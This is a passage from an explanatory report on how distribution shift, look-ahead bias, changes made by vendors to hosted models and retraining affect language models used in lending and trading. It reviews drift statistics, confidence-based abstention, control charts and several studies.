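| *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* | ChronoGPT-Instruct and conventional models | Label headlines | Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against up to 1.76 |
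| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Label headlines, given company and date | About a third of the effect went with recall |
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | GPT-4o | State past index values | Error of 0.61% before the cutoff, 16.9% after |

He, Lv and colleagues describe the bias as modest, and their design supports this for their own models. The test ran from 2008 to 2023, so the later versions could have learnt many of the outcomes in training, while the 1999 version could not have learnt any. If memorised outcomes had mattered much, the later versions should have done clearly better. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* provides similar evidence for larger models, whose results from 2014 to May 2020 were nearly equal to those of the final version of the same model.

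*DatedGPT* (2026), a later paper on the models that Yan and Tang describe, compares models from different developers on 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. For the 4-billion-parameter point-in-time model, a typical rise in the headline score was associated with a next-day return 0.296% higher. Access to later text did not reliably help, as the figure was lower for one conventional model (0.269% for Google's Gemma 3) and higher for another (0.353% for Llama 2).

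*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 for ChronoGPT, which is built to avoid leakage, and 1.76 for a conventional model. It concludes that at least 54% of the conventional models' performance survives without leakage. The remaining 46% is not an estimate of look-ahead bias, because the conventional models were also more capable. One of them was trained on about 31 times as much text as ChronoGPT.

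Most of these results are compatible, because the tasks differ. Lopez-Lira and colleagues ask GPT-4o directly for numbers that appear in many articles, so they measure how much it can recall. The trading studies measure how much recall affects a judgement about a headline, and most headlines concern ordinary days that few people wrote about afterwards. Model size probably matters too, since a small model can't store as many facts. Gao and colleagues used a much larger model than the other headline studies in the table, and their prompts included the company's name and the date, which would make recall easier.

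The largest claimed effect on trading comes from Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*. In this benchmark, LLMs manage a portfolio of five technology shares: Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. It compares April to September 2021, before the conventional models' cutoffs, with July to December 2024. Simply holding the five shares earned about 25% in each period. The table shows how many percentage points each strategy finished above or below that return.

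| Strategy | 2021 period | 2024 period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large (point-in-time) | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

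Memorised prices could explain why the three conventional models did so well in 2021, especially since one would expect memory to help most with five of the world's most discussed shares. But random trading, which doesn't use memorised prices, lost 10.3 points relative to holding the shares. With only five shares and six monthly decisions in each period, luck and market conditions could account for much of the change. Benhenda acknowledges that the benchmark needs more shares, industries and periods. DeepSeek's stated cutoff of July 2024 also reaches the start of the second period.

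Pitinf-Large and its two smaller versions, which also held steady, are commercial products from PiT-Inference. The paper's main text gives no affiliation for Benhenda and mentions no connection with the company, so readers can't tell how independent the comparison is. Because the models are proprietary, outsiders can't confirm their stated cutoff of January 2020 from the training data, though they can test it with questions. This benchmark alone isn't enough reason for a fund to choose these models.

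### What tests after the cutoff can settle

Testing a model only on outcomes from after its training cutoff ensures that it has not memorised them, provided the cutoff is correct. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, require this kind of guarantee about the training data for a prediction test to be valid. A published cutoff may cover only the first stage of training. For example, Llama 2's main training text ended in September 2022, but the data used to tune it ran to July 2023. A fund should use the later date and turn off web search during the test.

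A live test is stricter because the developer records each forecast before the outcome exists. The test doesn't rely on a model's stated training cutoff, and the developer can't adjust the prompt after seeing the result. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) applies this approach to economic indicators that governments have not yet published.

Both methods can show that a model forecasts better than chance in the months tested, as the 2024 headlines did for Llama 3.3, but not how much look-ahead bias there was in an earlier backtest. Sarkar and Vafa point out that some periods are easier to predict than others, so a biased model may do as well after its cutoff as before, and an unbiased one may do worse. Profits can also fall because other traders have started using the same signal. Running a point-in-time model over both periods would help by showing how much the difficulty had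 changed for a model with no memorised outcomes from either.

Small samples make the comparison even harder. Suppose a model predicts the direction of share prices correctly 56% of the time in a long backtest, but its true rate without memorised outcomes is 52%. With 250 independent forecasts after the cutoff, the standard error is about 3.2 points, so the fund could easily miss the difference. It would need about 625 forecasts for the gap to equal two standard errors, and more if many of them concern the same days. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of reporting a long backtest as the main result and a short test after the cutoff as a check. If there are enough later data to be informative, the test on those data should be the main result.

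The 18-month wait to see which borrowers default makes the problem worse for lenders. Suppose a bank chooses an LLM with a training cutoff of December 2025 and tests it on loans made from January to December 2026. The bank won't have the last outcomes until mid-2028. By then it may well have moved to a newer model, whose training text could cover much of the period in which those borrowers defaulted.

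## Monitoring inputs, confidence and outcomes

As soon as new texts come in, a bank or fund can look for signs that its model has become less reliable by comparing them with older texts and checking how confident the model is. Outcomes come later. Lenders wait longest for them, so they have the most reason to rely on the early checks. But these checks can't detect a pure concept shift, in which the relationship between texts and outcomes changes while the texts themselves don't, and they often flag harmless changes.

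### Comparing new texts with old ones

The most common drift statistic in lending is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the cases from a reference period into bands, for example by model score or by length of text, and compares each band's share then and now:

PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is band j's share in the reference period and Pⱼ is its current share. Suppose a bank divides borrowers into low, medium and high text-score bands, and the shares move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 35%, 30% and 35%. The low band adds −0.15 × ln 0.7, or 0.053, to the PSI. The medium band adds nothing, and the high band adds 0.15 × ln 1.75, or 0.084. The PSI is about 0.14.

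By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out that this rule of thumb ignores both the sample size and the number of bands. With three bands and only 40 new borrowers, chance alone produces a PSI above 0.15 about one time in twenty. With 1,000 new borrowers, chance produces a PSI above just 0.006 equally often. The bank's PSI of 0.14 could therefore easily be due to chance with 40 new borrowers, but almost certainly not with 1,000.

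Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how often this causes false alarms. He drew daily batches at random from a set of census records with 14 variables, so nothing had changed and every alarm was false. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, which is common in finance, the PSI set off alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on an average of 12.2 days with 150, and on 1.6 days with 200. Singh used ten bands per variable, and with 50 records chance alone gives each variable an average PSI of about 0.18. A lender that approves 50 business loans a month would have the same problem.

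A bank can set a better threshold by simulation. It draws thousands of samples from the reference shares, each the size of the current sample, calculates the PSI of each, and uses the value that only 5% of them exceed. But in very large samples, even trivial changes can be statistically significant. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%. They suggest also reporting the overlap between the two distributions, which is calculated by taking the smaller of the two shares in each band and adding them up. In the example with three score bands, the overlap is 85%, a figure that a credit committee can understand without knowing statistics.

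The PSI has another weakness with text, because rare bands can dominate it. If a phrase used to appear in one file in 10,000 and now appears in 2%, its band alone adds 0.105. If it never appeared before, the PSI is infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M:

JS = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(q ‖ M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, which makes it suitable for comparing the frequencies of thousands of words. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that it is less sensitive. It is only 0.017 for the three score bands, and for small changes it is generally about an eighth of the PSI, so a bank can't use the same threshold for both measures.

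Neither measure recognises that "bankrupt" and "insolvent" mean almost the same thing. For that, analysts can compare text embeddings, the vectors into which a language model turns each text. The simplest measure is the distance between the average old vector and the average new one, but it misses some changes. If very good and very bad news both become more common, the average may stay where it was. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole sets of vectors. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses this version:

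MMD² = average similarity among new texts + average similarity among old texts − 2 × average similarity between new and old texts

The similarity of vectors u and v is exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If texts have an average similarity of 0.6 within each period and 0.5 between periods, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2.

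Another method is to train a classifier to tell old texts from new ones and test it on held-out texts. An AUROC near 0.5 means that it can't tell them apart. If the classifier is simple, an analyst can also see which words it relies on, and so find out what changed. The analyst needs to remove dates from the texts before training, or the classifier will succeed just by detecting "2026".

In Singh's test, this kind of classifier caused few false alarms in batches of 200, but it detected at most 46% of the changes he made to people's ages, and MMD with its default settings detected almost none. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a simple comparison of each variable's distribution, did best. This ranking of methods is less reliable than the result for the PSI. Singh writes that a correction for testing many variables greatly reduced false alarms, but the counts in his tables are identical with and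 without it.

### Why a large shift may be harmless

The invented bank example shows that a drift statistic is a poor measure of harm. In the first three rows of the table, the PSI compares the share of files that contain the sentence about a fully drawn credit line. In the last row, a new rule requires companies to write about the climate, and the share of files that mention it rises from 10% to 90%. The climate paragraph is unrelated to default, and the model gives it no weight.

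| Invented case, 1,000 files | PSI | Customary reading | Defaults the model predicts | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.27 | Substantial change | 76 | 76 |
| Label shift | 0.01 | No substantial change | 46 | 120 |
| Concept shift | 0 | No substantial change | 40 | 40 |
| New climate paragraph | 3.5 | Substantial change | 40 | 40 |

The PSI is high in the two cases where the model's probabilities are still right, and near zero in the two where they are wrong. Under concept shift, the files could be word for word the same as before. The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the distance between embeddings would then be zero, and the classifier trained to tell old files from new ones would do no better than chance. The model's scores would also be the same, even though they would now rank companies in the wrong order.

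The new paragraph, however, would set off almost any alarm based on the texts. A classifier that looked only for the word "climate" would tell old files from new with an AUROC of 0.9. The bank can avoid this false alarm by calculating the PSI on the model's scores, which don't change because the model ignores the paragraph. But scores can also change when the model is working well, since a good model's scores should rise if borrowers have become riskier.

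Tests in other fields suggest that the problem isn't limited to invented examples. For models that process wireless signals, *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) reports that an alarm based on input drift flagged 43% of periods in one harmless condition but only 13% in another where performance was much worse. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), which studies classifiers that recognise AI-written text, reports that AUROC tended to fall less when new texts' embeddings were further from those of the training texts, on all three measures of distance.

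*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a model that predicts a mental-health outcome from 22 variables. As the model's predictions got worse, tests found no change in the three variables that most influenced its predictions. Some Jensen–Shannon alerts occurred, but they came from chance fluctuations.

Drift statistics are still useful for finding changes that someone can explain. Tracking the length of notes, for example, would have alerted the South American lender when its officers began to write less. An input alarm can also reveal a new news supplier, a change of document template or a broken file converter. An analyst then has to read some of the new texts to judge whether the change affects the model.

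### When the model's confidence can be trusted

Confidence is available for every text, so a bank can use it to decide which outputs to accept and which to send to a person, a practice called abstention. Abstention works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and that may stop being true under distribution shift.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, using models that mark the names of people, organisations and places. This step helps banks and funds link a text to the right company. They trained BERT and a small generative model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on 1,014 sentences from financial agreements filed with the US regulator. They then tested both models on about 300 sentences each from filings, financial news and general tweets.

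For BERT, confidence is the average probability of the chosen labels. For Qwen, several measures were tried. One is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens in the answer, and another uses only the tokens in the name. A third is the number of answers, out of five attempts, that contain the name. AUROC here is the probability that a correct name gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

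| | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, F1 | 70.3 | 38.3 | 24.1 |
| Qwen, F1 | 37.4 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| BERT's confidence, AUROC | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Qwen, whole answer, AUROC | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Qwen, name only, AUROC | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Qwen, agreement of five answers, AUROC | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

BERT's confidence predicted its mistakes very well on filings. On news and tweets, BERT made many more mistakes, and its confidence predicted them only weakly. Of Qwen's three confidence measures, the probability of the whole answer was the best on filings but the weakest on both news and tweets, so a bank that chose a measure based on filings alone would pick the worst one for the other two.

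Zheng and colleagues suggest that this happens because most tokens in an answer are brackets, quotation marks and other formatting, which the model predicts with near certainty whatever the text. Suppose an answer has 16 such tokens, each with a probability of 1, and a four-token name. If each token in the name has a probability of 0.3, the whole answer gets 0.3 to the power of 4/20, or 0.79. If each has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer gets 0.98, so a difference of 0.6 in the name's token probabilities becomes a difference of only 0.19 for the whole answer.

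To test abstention, the researchers ranked sentences by Qwen's confidence and counted how many contained at least one error. On filings, 34.3% of all sentences had an error, but fewer than 2% did among the 40% with the highest confidence. On news, the error rate fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25% when the model answered only a small share of sentences. On tweets, about 95% of sentences had an error, and the researchers could not find a usefully large error-free group with any measure of confidence.

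The result for filings is less impressive when measured by name rather than by sentence. A sentence with no names counts as correct if the model finds none, and the model's confidence, which is the probability of its whole answer, tends to be high for such sentences. Many of the most trusted sentences therefore probably contained no names. When the researchers ranked the names that Qwen extracted from filings and kept the 60% it was most confident about, the share of correct names rose only from 40.5% to 56.4%. BERT did much better, with 98.7% of the most trusted half of its names correct.

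High confidence can also be misleading. Agreement among five answers was much better calibrated than the token probabilities, but on news and tweets it was poorly calibrated for the names with the most agreement. On tweets, the model repeatedly mislabelled prominent capitalised words as people or organisations in all five answers. Abstention did help with invented names, meaning names that did not appear in the sentence. On tweets, 67% of them were in the least confident third.

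The models and the training set were very small, so larger LLMs may do better. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen scored 46.2 on filings, 52.1 on news and 47.7 on tweets, but the researchers trained it only once. Its whole-answer probability also became a worse guide on tweets. The tweets were about general topics, so they are an extreme test rather than a sample of what investors post. The three sets also differ in date, subject and annotation rules, so writing style can't explain the whole drop.

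Zheng and colleagues recommend screening for severe shift first, using confidence only on familiar kinds of text, and sending everything else to people. They did not build or test the screening step. A classifier trained to distinguish old text from new could probably tell tweets from filings easily, but the evidence on drift statistics suggests that subtler changes would be hard to screen for.

Average confidence is an equally poor measure of overall accuracy. In *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models*, sentiment models' confidence fell by at most 13.1% on posts about COVID, much less than their accuracy did. The paper states that its confidence-based measures detected every shift but gives no false alarm rate, so the result is hard to interpret, since even a detector that always signaled a shift would detect every one.

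Some measures of quality improve while a model's accuracy falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08 over 100 turns of dialogue, while a measure of how stable its answers were rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bank that keeps many loan files in one long conversation could have the same problem.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

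Several methods try to calculate a model's current accuracy before any outcomes are available. Each replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption about what has stayed the same.

| Method | How it works | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Treats the model's probabilities as the expected outcomes | The model is calibrated on the new texts |
| Importance weighting | Gives old cases more weight if they resemble the new ones | p(y \| x) has not changed |
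| Label-shift estimation | Finds the default rate that explains the new predictions | p(x \| y) has not changed |
| Learned evaluator | Predicts accuracy from the size and type of shift | New shifts resemble those it learnt from |

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual assumption behind importance weighting, that only the mix of texts has changed. In the invented bank's covariate shift, the sentence appears in 30% of files instead of 10%. The bank gives old files with the sentence a weight of 3 and the rest a weight of 0.78, and gets the correct total of 76 defaults. Under concept shift the mix of files stays the same, so all the weights are 1 and the method does not detect the change.

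Label-shift estimation assumes that failing and healthy companies each write as they did before, as *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) sets out. In the old data, half of the failing companies' files contained the sentence, as did one in twelve of the healthy ones'. If r is the new default rate, the share of files with the sentence should be

r × 0.5 + (1 − r) × 0.083

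In the recession this share is 0.133, which correctly gives r = 0.12, or 120 defaults. But if the bank applies the same formula to the covariate shift, where the share is 0.30, it gets r = 0.52 and expects 520 defaults when there will be 76.

Average confidence is the easiest method to use, since it needs only the model's probabilities. The software company NannyML offers a well-known version. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that average confidence usually overestimates performance after concept shift. Suppose the invented bank flags every file with the sentence. The model's probabilities imply that 20 of the 100 flagged companies will default, but only 2 do.

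*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tested a method meant to reduce this dependence on the model's own predictions. The method measures how far the model's probabilities would have to move to match the shares of each label in the training data. Most of its error-rate estimates were within 0.1 of the true rate, and it performed better than average confidence when predictions drifted away from the training shares. For a lender, an error of 0.1 is larger than many default rates. The training shares are also out of date in a recession, so they would be the wrong reference.

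A learned evaluator, as in *Learning to Evaluate* (2026), needs many earlier shifts for which the true accuracy is known. A fund could collect these from years of daily returns, but a lender with one recession in its data has few examples to learn from. *Suitability Filter* (2025) addresses the easier question of whether accuracy has deteriorated at all, which is often enough to decide whether someone should investigate.

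The bank can calculate several of these estimates and compare them. A wide gap means that the result depends heavily on what caused the shift. Even estimates that agree can all miss the same concept shift.

### Charts, missed payments and audits

Outcomes are the only direct evidence of whether a model's predictions are right. A control chart shows whether outcomes have changed by more than chance would explain. Suppose a bank makes 500 loans a month and expects 20 of them (4%) to default. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 4.4. A common alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the average, which is about 33 defaults in this example.

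This chart reacts slowly to small changes. If the default rate rises to 5%, the average month has 25 defaults, and the bank would wait an average of about 22 months to see more than 33 in a month. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) is faster because it adds up small excesses. Each month the bank takes the number of defaults, subtracts 22.5 and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. With the alarm set at 18, it would detect the rise in about eight months, and false alarms would still be very rare. In practice borrowers default together, so both thresholds would need to be higher.

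The bank should also chart defaults separately for groups of borrowers with different predicted risks. In the invented example of concept shift, total defaults stay at 40, so a single chart of all borrowers would show no change, but a chart of companies with the credit-line sentence would show defaults falling from 20 to 2.

Raising an alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor can miss more shifts and take longer to raise an alarm. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of monitoring for clinical risk models, raised the threshold from four to eight standard deviations. False alarms fell more than fivefold, but the monitor found 38 of 48 artificial shifts instead of 41, and the average delay before an alarm rose from about 1,800 patients to 3,400. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of statistics a bank monitors. If it checks 20 a week and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm,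 about two weeks in three will have at least one.

For lenders, the bigger delay comes from waiting for defaults. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* went off soon after the model began to fail, but with realistic delays it did not go off before the simulation ended.

Early signs of trouble can reveal problems before final loan outcomes are known. *JevRisk* (2026) takes several from European Banking Authority guidelines, including payments that are 5 to 30 days late, overdue debts at other lenders and months in which a customer exceeds a card limit. In its data from the consumer lender Home Credit, 11.0% of applicants had an overdue debt elsewhere, but only 1.7% had one that the other lender had recorded as bad or sold. Late payments are therefore much more common than serious losses, and the relation between them can change. For example,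 if a government lets borrowers postpone payments during a crisis, missed payments may fall while the borrowers' finances get worse.

Early default counts understate the eventual total because new loans have had less time to default. The chain ladder, a method from insurance, corrects for this. If 8 borrowers from this year's loans have defaulted after six months, and a quarter of the eventual defaults on earlier loans had happened by that age, the estimated total is 32. But if a recession makes borrowers default sooner, so that 40% of defaults have already happened, the true total will be 20.

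*Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) compares alarms based on raw early counts with alarms based on counts corrected by the chain ladder. Raw counts led to 120 alarms, 15 of them false, and missed no changes. Corrected counts led to 78 alarms, 3 of them false, but missed 6 changes. When the paper allowed each alarm to match only one change, the correction cut false alarms from 32 to 9 but raised missed changes from 1 to 20. Another model, which tried to learn the delays from the data, predicted only 64% of the actual seven-year default rate in 2006–2012, so a lender in a financial crisis would have been better off without its estimate.

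People can also check a sample of outputs by hand, which takes days instead of months. If a model normally classifies the tone of 90% of texts correctly, an accuracy estimate from 100 random texts has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A check of that size would probably reveal a fall to 80%, but not one to 87%.

To use reviewers' time better, a bank might check a larger share of the model's low-confidence outputs, but it then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose the model has low confidence in 1,000 of 10,000 texts, and reviewers check 50 from each group. They find that 30 of the low-confidence outputs and 48 of the others are right. The simple average is 78%, but weighting by group size gives an estimated accuracy of about 92% across all the texts. The sample also needs to include high-confidence outputs because these can be wrong too, as with the tweets.

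Audits work best for checking the labels a model assigns to text, because a reviewer can tell whether a loan officer's note was mislabeled but not whether the borrower will repay. If audits still find few mistakes while early arrears rise among borrowers the model rated as safe, the bank has reason to suspect that the link between text and default has changed.

### When a vendor changes the model

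When a bank uses an LLM hosted by a vendor, the vendor may change the model, its settings or the computers it runs on while the texts and the economy stay the same. If the bank feeds the LLM's scores into its own credit model, even a more capable LLM can cause problems by scoring the same texts differently.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes in 189 hosted models from ten providers over more than four months. Every hour they sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens in its reply. These vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages from one day to the next and looked for jumps far outside the usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per model per year. Of these, 34 were in models with openly available weights,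 and none were in OpenAI's 19 models.

The method costs about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the models the researchers could reach on one large marketplace returned log probabilities. It also can't show whether a change matters. One of the 37 changes was probably only a superficial one in how the provider converted tokens into text. When the researchers asked two providers about earlier suspected changes, neither would give details, and one said it made changes regularly.

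*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that needs only the model's ordinary output. The researchers searched for prompts where the two most likely first words were almost tied, so that even a tiny change in the model would change which was more likely. They monitored 53 hosted models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, confirmed by a provider's public change log, requests for a Mistral model had started going to a different, larger model.

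Faults can change a model's outputs just as deliberate changes can. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), two bugs made some Claude outputs worse between 5 August and 5 September 2025, including outputs for customers using its programming interface (API). User reports helped Anthropic find the bugs. Small tests can easily miss such faults. If a bug affects 1% of requests, a daily check of 15 requests has only a 14% chance of including an affected request.

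Default settings can also affect the quality of a model's answers. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding tool, Claude Code. The change made answers worse for some users but did not affect the API.

Announced upgrades also need testing, even when the new version is better on average. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted questions that an old model got right and its successor got wrong. On one set of programming problems, each of five updates caused 17 to 40 such failures among the 121 to 296 problems the old model had solved. The new model's confidence helped predict which multiple-choice answers would go wrong, but no measure worked best for every task and update.

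The choice of prompt can increase the number of errors introduced by changing models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares two prompts for judging whether a document answers a query. In nearly every model family, changing the model turned many more correct judgements into incorrect ones with one prompt than with the other.

The most useful test for a bank is to keep a fixed set of past files and score them again every week. Because the texts stay the same, distribution shift can't explain a change in the scores. The bank first has to measure how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran financial tasks 16 times per condition with randomness in word choice turned off. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters always gave identical answers, but the rate of identical answers was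 only 12.5% for a model with 120 billion parameters. The comparison includes only one model of that size. It also counts different wording as a different answer even if the facts are the same, while the variation that matters to a lender is in scores and decisions.

Suppose 4 of 200 archived files usually switch between approval and refusal from one run to the next. If 15 switch one week, chance is very unlikely to explain it, and the bank should ask the vendor what happened. It should also check whether the average score has changed, because a small rise could push many borrowers over the refusal threshold.

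*Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) recommends requesting a specific version of the model, repeating a fixed set of tests after any change, and recording the version and settings with every output. Requesting a specific version would not have protected customers from the bugs in 2025. The records are still useful to a lender because several versions of the model may have scored the same year's loans by the time defaults are known 18 months later.

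## What retraining and updating can repair

A bank or fund whose model has become less accurate can retrain it, give it newer text or correct its probabilities. These remedies suit different kinds of shift, and concept shift is the hardest to repair because it requires retraining on new outcomes. Results also depend on the method of retraining. On StockTwits posts, three ways of using past data led to next-month F1 scores almost ten points apart. A fund can retrain every month, but a lender has to wait for defaults, and by then the conditions it is retraining for may have ended.

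### Three ways to retrain

The BERT scores given earlier for StockTwits posts came from a model that Guo and colleagues updated every month by training the previous month's model on the new posts. They also tried training a new model each month, using either all the posts so far or only the latest month's. The table shows BERT's F1 scores.

| Training strategy | Same month | Next month | Drop | Bearish posts, next month |
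|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, all past months | 67.4 | 66.2 | 1.19 | 43.0 |
| New model, latest month only | 72.5 | 67.8 | 4.70 | 45.2 |
| Previous model, updated | 79.1 | 75.8 | 3.31 | 59.5 |

Training on all past months gave the smallest drop in score but also the lowest score on new posts. A model that starts with a low score has less room to drop. As an extreme example, if 80% of posts are bullish in both months, a classifier that labels every post bullish has an average F1 of about 44 each month. Its score doesn't drop, but it never identifies a bearish post. A fund uses its model only on new posts, so it should choose the updated model, whose next-month score is 8.0 points above the second best.

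It isn't clear why updating worked so much better. The updated model had also trained on every earlier month, so it had no more data than the model trained on all months at once. However, it was trained on the newest posts last, which probably gave them more influence. Training only on recent data can be worse than training on a long history. An LSTM, which had no pretraining to build on, scored 71.0 on the next month when trained on all past months, compared with 62.2 when trained on the latest month only.

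Lenders can't copy this monthly schedule, because their labels don't arrive with the text as those on StockTwits do.

### A detector and a vote

Guo and colleagues also designed a repair that leaves the monthly models unchanged. A small neural network, the detector, takes the current model's vector for a post and predicts whether the model will misclassify that post. To train the detector, they ran each monthly model on posts from later months. They kept the posts that the later month's own model classified correctly and, among these, marked the ones the older model got wrong.

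If the detector doesn't flag a new post, the current model's answer stands. If it does, the answer comes from a weighted vote of the last three monthly models:

ŷ = α₀Mₜ(x) + α₁Mₜ₋₁(x) + α₂Mₜ₋₂(x)

Here Mₜ(x) is the current model's prediction for post x, and a linear regression on earlier posts sets the weights α. The researchers fitted the detector and the weights on data up to June 2015 and tested them on the following 18 months. They also tried two existing methods. One masks the 250 words whose importance to the model varied most from month to month, to remove words linked to the label by coincidence, such as "Tesla". The other adds copies of posts in which an antonym replaces a word that seems to determine the label.

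| BERT, updated monthly | Next-month F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 78.07 | 2.05 |
| Detector and vote | 78.70 | 1.42 |
| Masking unstable words | 75.87 | 2.18 |
| Adding posts with antonyms | 74.88 | 2.02 |

The detector and vote cut the drop by 31%, or only 0.63 F1 points. The gain was 0.36 points for RoBERTa and 0.65 for FinBERT. The drop was slightly smaller with the antonym method than with no repair, but the next-month score was more than three points lower.

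BERT's detector found 86% of the errors, but only 23% of the posts it flagged were errors. It left unflagged 80% of the posts that BERT classified correctly. These rates imply that 1,000 posts would contain about 65 errors, and that the detector would find 56 of them while also flagging about 187 correct classifications. Detection would be harder in live use, because the test left out posts that even the later month's model got wrong.

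False alarms do little harm when the three models agree, since the vote then gives the same answer as before. But false alarms would waste the time of anyone reviewing flagged posts. Applying the vote to every post would have been a useful comparison, because it might have achieved the same small gain without a detector.

### Six years of annual reports

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested updating over a longer period. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time in order, using about 500 reports per year. The model had to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after filing. The paper calls this a sentiment task, although the labels record price movements. After each year's training, the researchers tested the model on 50 held-out reports from every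 year and averaged the results separately for years it had already trained on and for later years.

| Method | What it changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA and ACE | Instructions or notes in the prompt | Fell on later years |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | All weights | Stayed near 50% |
| Self-distillation (SDFT) | All weights, kept close to the previous year's model | Rose to about 62% on later years |
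| SDPO | All weights, using the model's own better and worse answers | Held up on later years |
| GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | All weights | Fell on past and later years |
| Cartridges | A learned prefix placed before the report | About 55–58% throughout |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, reset after each report | Averaged 46.9% |

Updating the weights did not consistently beat putting information in the prompt. Self-distillation did best, but GRPO, which also changes all the weights, did poorly on later years, and so did the two prompt methods. Cartridges did fairly well without changing the weights. The comparison may have been unfair to ordinary fine-tuning, which used a tenth of self-distillation's learning rate and only about 16 training steps a year. The researchers lowered the rate because the model collapsed at the higher one.

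The 62% is also weak evidence of skill. Once the model had trained on 2019, 2020 was the only later year left, so the figure seems to come from 50 reports, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Self-distillation also scored only about 50% on the years it had already trained on, which would be surprising if it had learnt a lasting link between reports and returns. Many companies file in February or March, just before or during the crash of March 2020, so a model that usually answered "down" could have done well that year. Comparing the model with a baseline that always gives each year's more common answer would help rule this out.

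The paper also tested whether the methods could replace outdated facts, using changes to Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. In the cleaner of two versions, self-distillation learnt almost none of the changed facts, though it did not damage the model's knowledge of the unchanged ones. GRPO reached an F1 of about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. If a bank needs its model to use a company's latest debt figure, putting that figure in the prompt is much safer than trying to train it into the weights.

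### Looking up current documents

Retrieval automates this by searching a store of documents for passages related to a question and adding them to the prompt. In *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs*, Han, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval on 480 earnings calls by 24 companies. They built a store from calls held between 2020 and 2023, added 96 calls from 2024, and asked 349 questions that required the new calls. Many of the questions, such as which quarter had the highest profit margin, required several passages to answer.

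| What GPT-4o-mini received | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from an ordinary search | 39.0% | 40.6% | 20.5% |
| Passages from a time-aware search | 61.7% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| The right passages | 87.4% | 4.4% | 8.2% |

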